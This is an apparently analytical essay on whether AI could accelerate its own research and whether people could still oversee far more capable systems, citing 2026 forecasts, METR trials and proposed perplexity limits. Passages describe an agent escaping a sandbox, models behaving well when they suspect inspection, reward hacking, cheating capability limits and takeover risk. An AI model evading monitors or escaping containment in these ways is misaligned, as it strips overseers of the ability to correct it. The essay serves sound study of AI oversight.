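The sample was small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and asked early participants to recommend others. People who think the subject is silly were less likely to be on the list or to accept. The difference between company and university researchers could mean that those at companies had seen better evidence, or that people who believe in rapid progress prefer to work where they expect it to happen.

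In four interviews, researchers described a path for AI from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. A little over a year later, METR's figure for task length had reached 27 hours. This comes close to testing some of the researchers' expectations, but the figure is for tasks with checkable answers, not open-ended projects.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If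 METR's central estimate is right, the actual speed-up at Anthropic was well above that.

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that simply extending the trend, with each speed-up leading to the next, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast from the same month by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in May, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

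Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*"Sock puppets"*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). His forecast goes further than the others because it concerns who would be in control as well as how capable the machines would be.

The sceptics mostly accept that AI is improving fast but dispute whether the improvement will feed on itself. Naam still thought in September that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models had failed METR's open-ended tasks and thought a fuller picture would take much more work. Cotra extends the trend from one year of acceleration at one company, which requires the large assumption that progress on open-ended tasks will keep up with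 progress on other tasks, or that research can do without the open-ended ones.

People who expected slow AI progress have been wrong more often in recent years than people who expected fast progress, which gives the second group's forecasts some weight. But that record covers predictions of how capable models would become, and a forecaster can be right about that and still be wrong about the feedback loop.

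### Measurements that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials that compare a newer model with an older one, because these would measure the research gain directly. METR ran a small trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

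Comparing this with the threshold requires knowing how far apart the two models are on Epoch's index. A 1.8-fold gain amounts to 15 per cent a point if they differ by about four points. If labour is only a third of research effort, they would have to differ by less than a point and a half for the gain to meet the threshold. The trial covered a single task with an easily measured result, the kind AI does best, so a similar trial on choosing or interpreting experiments would probably find a smaller gain.

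Other gaps in the evidence would cost the companies little to fill:

- *The training compute behind each model.* Added to OpenAI's loss figures, it would show how much of the break in February 2026 came from larger training runs.
- *The division of research spending* between staff, experiments and running AI. This would replace the guesses behind r and allow the calculation that doesn't rely on staff surveys.
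- *The share of technical advances that AI produced*, with enough detail for outsiders to tell an important discovery from a routine improvement.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep all three secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. An evaluator with METR's access could estimate the loop's strength from this data and publish only the estimate, but outsiders would again have to trust it without being able to check it.

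A company could measure how much AI speeds up its research without revealing its methods. It could give the same research team, with the same stock of chips, each new model as it arrives, and record how quickly the team improves its algorithms. If the research gain per index point rose from one model to the next and passed the threshold, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be strong. If the gain levelled off while the company's overall progress kept accelerating, the acceleration would more likely be due to extra chips and staff.

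## Whether people could still understand and direct far more capable systems

The argument's last step is that people would lose their understanding of machines far more capable than they are, and their influence over them. Without this step, even a self-sustaining feedback loop would not take control away from people. The catastrophic risk lies here, because people who can't direct the machines can't correct a mistake either. The September 2026 warning and Paul Christiano's forecast of a takeover are both about this step.

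Ministers control experts by getting second opinions and dismissing them, but far more capable AI systems could weaken both methods. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is worth little, and ministers can't dismiss an adviser when no one else can do the work.

### When only part of the world speeds up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The compression would make no difference if people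 also thought and talked ten times as fast, but technology can speed up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration and compare it to living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a four-year term of office would span as much technological change as the 40 years from 1985 to 2025. A three-year lawsuit would end with a ruling on technology as outdated as 30-year-old technology is today.

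MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a great deal, but people still need time to read the advice, and parliaments still need time to meet. People can also govern fast machines by making rules in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, so nobody has to follow every trade. This works because people know what a crash looks like and because a trading program can't overrule the exchange. With a completely new technology, regulators may not know what to measure, and a system that is better at hacking than they are might disable the halt.

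Speed also pressures people to delegate decisions. If one army's weapons choose targets in a second and its opponent's take a minute because an officer must decide, the opponent has a strong reason to take the officer out of the decision. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

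### Danger without an explosion

Soares and Bensinger argue in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that machines might also overpower people before improving themselves very much. The first general AI might be so convoluted that it could work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it could work out how to improve itself. They think the past decade has made this more plausible, because developers have learned to build capable systems without understanding intelligence. They still expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly improve until it left people far behind.

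One reader objected that the essay plays down how central self-improvement used to be at MIRI, where Soares and Bensinger worked. MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a self-improving AI. The correction is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument, because a system that is good enough at designing viruses or breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it had no talent for AI research. Nanotechnological weapons are a less convincing example, since nobody has shown that they are possible.

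OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Escaping a sandbox is far less serious than overpowering humanity, but it happened without an intelligence explosion. A chip shortage that slowed the feedback loop would therefore give people more time to deal with the danger, but would not remove it.

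### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind, including a machine's, can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that a laptop can run every program a supercomputer can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds that can create explanations also differ only in speed and memory. On this view, Vinge's dog can't learn physics, but a person could understand a superintelligence's theory given enough time, using paper and computers to make up for a limited memory.

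The comparison with computers does not show that people could understand a far more capable system, because a person with enough paper could carry out every step of an AI system's program by hand and still have no idea what it was doing. Deutsch's conclusion also depends on the claim that people can break any explanation into parts they can grasp. The history of science gives this claim some support, since people have learned to work with quantum mechanics using brains that evolved for hunting. But the record is selective, because nobody can list the ideas that people were unable to have.

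Even if Deutsch is right, people could be far too slow to keep up. If a machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, it does about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. An explanation is usually much shorter than the work behind it, so suppose people can absorb the result in a thousandth of those 2,700 years. They would still need almost three years to learn what the machine worked out in one day, and by then it would have done about a thousand more days' work.

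Deutsch gives people a good reason to demand explanations from machines and to expect to understand some of them. But being able to understand eventually is of little help to a government that has to decide within days.

### Checking an answer without finding it

People may not need to know how a machine found an answer if they can check it. For example, finding a factor of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 attempts, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

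When an answer is very long, a computer can check it. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Reading it at ten pages a day would take about four years. But when AI systems write a proof in a formal language, a much simpler program can check every step, however long the proof is. Mathematicians then don't have to trust the AI systems. They still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intend, but it is far shorter than the proof.

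So a simple checker can verify the work of a far more capable system, at least in mathematics, without anyone needing to understand the result. Journals and conferences could try to preserve human understanding by requiring it for publication, for example by asking authors to explain their proofs. This would work only if reviewers could tell an author who understands a proof from one who has rehearsed an AI-written explanation. Reviewers would also have more papers to judge if AI made papers easier to write.

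Most important decisions can't be proven right. If an AI system recommends a tax reform, nobody can confirm beforehand that it will work, and ten years of results may not show whether it did, because so much else will have changed. AI systems also produce far more text than people can read. According to the estimate in the September warning, OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read roughly 160,000 tokens, so reading one day's output would take more than 60 million people.

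People would have to check samples instead. Suppose inspectors look at 1,000 randomly chosen actions and recognise every harmful one they see.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones, and a single rare action could be disastrous. It also fails if a system behaves well whenever it suspects an inspection. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting models to become more aware of being tested and today's main auditing methods to become less reliable. Other AI systems could read everything that people can't, but people would then need a way to check those systems.

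### Enhanced people

People might also raise their own abilities, but genetic enhancement would be far too slow to keep pace with an explosion. A child born in 2027 would start doing research around 2050, whereas Forethought's 40 remaining doublings of software efficiency would take ten years at three months each.

Brain implants could arrive sooner and would work in adults. Elon Musk backs this approach, according to Mills, although Musk also expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors". An implant could give its owner instant access to a machine's knowledge, but the brain would still work at its old speed. A person who needs one second to approve a decision can approve at most 28,800 in an eight-hour day, however fast the implant is. If the implant makes the decisions itself, the person has the same problem of directing an AI system, now inside the skull. Hutter similarly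 predicted that the artificial part would eventually do nearly all the thinking.

A person copied into software could match the machines' speed, since the copy would run on the same chips. But nobody can make such a copy yet, while AI researchers are already automating their own work. Probably only a few people would be copied at first. Everyone else would then depend on minds that thought thousands of times faster than their own, and those minds' human origins would be only mildly reassuring.

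### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

If people can't keep up with AI, they could try to limit how far ahead it gets. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

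They sounded different in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would need something like global surveillance. The two positions are compatible, because a company can refuse to build something it can't prevent others from building. But a limit would protect people only if the others accepted it too. There is some sign that they might, since the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

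#### Measuring the gap by perplexity

Altman and Brockman back the use of perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed as a measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss that OpenAI had just published. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 at a loss of 0.76 and 2 at a loss of 0.69.

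Pachocki wants companies to agree not to pass a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the tools now used to read a model's written reasoning. They would have to agree quickly, because at the pace METR measured after February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss curve, but he doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit. One problem is that each company tests its models on its own code, so their losses can't be compared. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a word, with a total loss of 1.4. The one that treats the word as a single token has a loss of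 1.4 per token, while the one that splits it in two averages 0.7 and looks much closer to the limit.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that a limit on pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Companies that had reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be "a more dangerous path". A model trained for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't want. Lorica notes in summarising the reply that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

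Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share most of these worries. Companies would accumulate discoveries they could not use, which someone might steal or a company might use all at once when the limit loosened. Companies could also cheat. A model altered so that it never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, yet it could be almost as capable as before. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, even in its present form, because it would give people more time and governments or companies could improve it later. They think an outside body could compare companies' models fairly easily by testing them all on the same text.

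It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that freely downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved 52 per cent as fast as the best freely downloadable models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Technology that would have advanced ten times as fast as before might then advance five times as fast, bringing 20 years of change in a four-year term of office instead of 40. This would help, but institutions would still have to work faster than usual.

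Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That description is fair until someone settles these points. Kaplan's reply offers part of an answer, proposing outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The yardstick also measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show how far the model has passed people in science or persuasion. A limit based on whether people can still monitor the models would suit the purpose better, and Altman and Brockman do want the first limit to depend on that.

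### Whether people should hand over decisions

Limits on capability would not settle which decisions people should keep. The leaders of AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

People who hold this view often compare it to driving. Once statistics show that driverless cars are safer, they say, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, they argue, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it shared their values, he would rather let it choose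 both humanity's direction and its own.

Opponents of handing control to AI value human control even when machines might decide better. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman considers handing over control a "terrible idea" and warns that it could happen by accident or by design. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

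Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they feel it is inevitable, rather than because they think it is good. He urged his listeners to reject the consensus.

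Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

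Critics doubt that this fits what Amodei said before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks his writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements support the opposite conclusion. The earlier remarks are mixed. In February he said that people would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI, which is consistent with his distinction if he meant particular tasks. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. A 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because it describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, and deciding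 who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

The comparison with driving is a much stronger argument for handing over some decisions than others. Nearly everyone agrees on what a safe journey is, companies can count crashes over millions of trips, and a government can take the cars off the road if the figures turn out to be wrong. Governing a society is different because people disagree about what a good one is, and nobody can test the results millions of times. A superintelligence that controlled the economy and the army might also be impossible to remove. Even so, a government could hand over nearly all its decisions, one well-tested task at a time, without ever choosing to let AI govern.

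In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He may be too pessimistic about limits that rise only as fast as people's ability to monitor the machines. But even a decision not to build would depend on an inspector whom rival companies and governments would let in, which Altman and Brockman have yet to supply.
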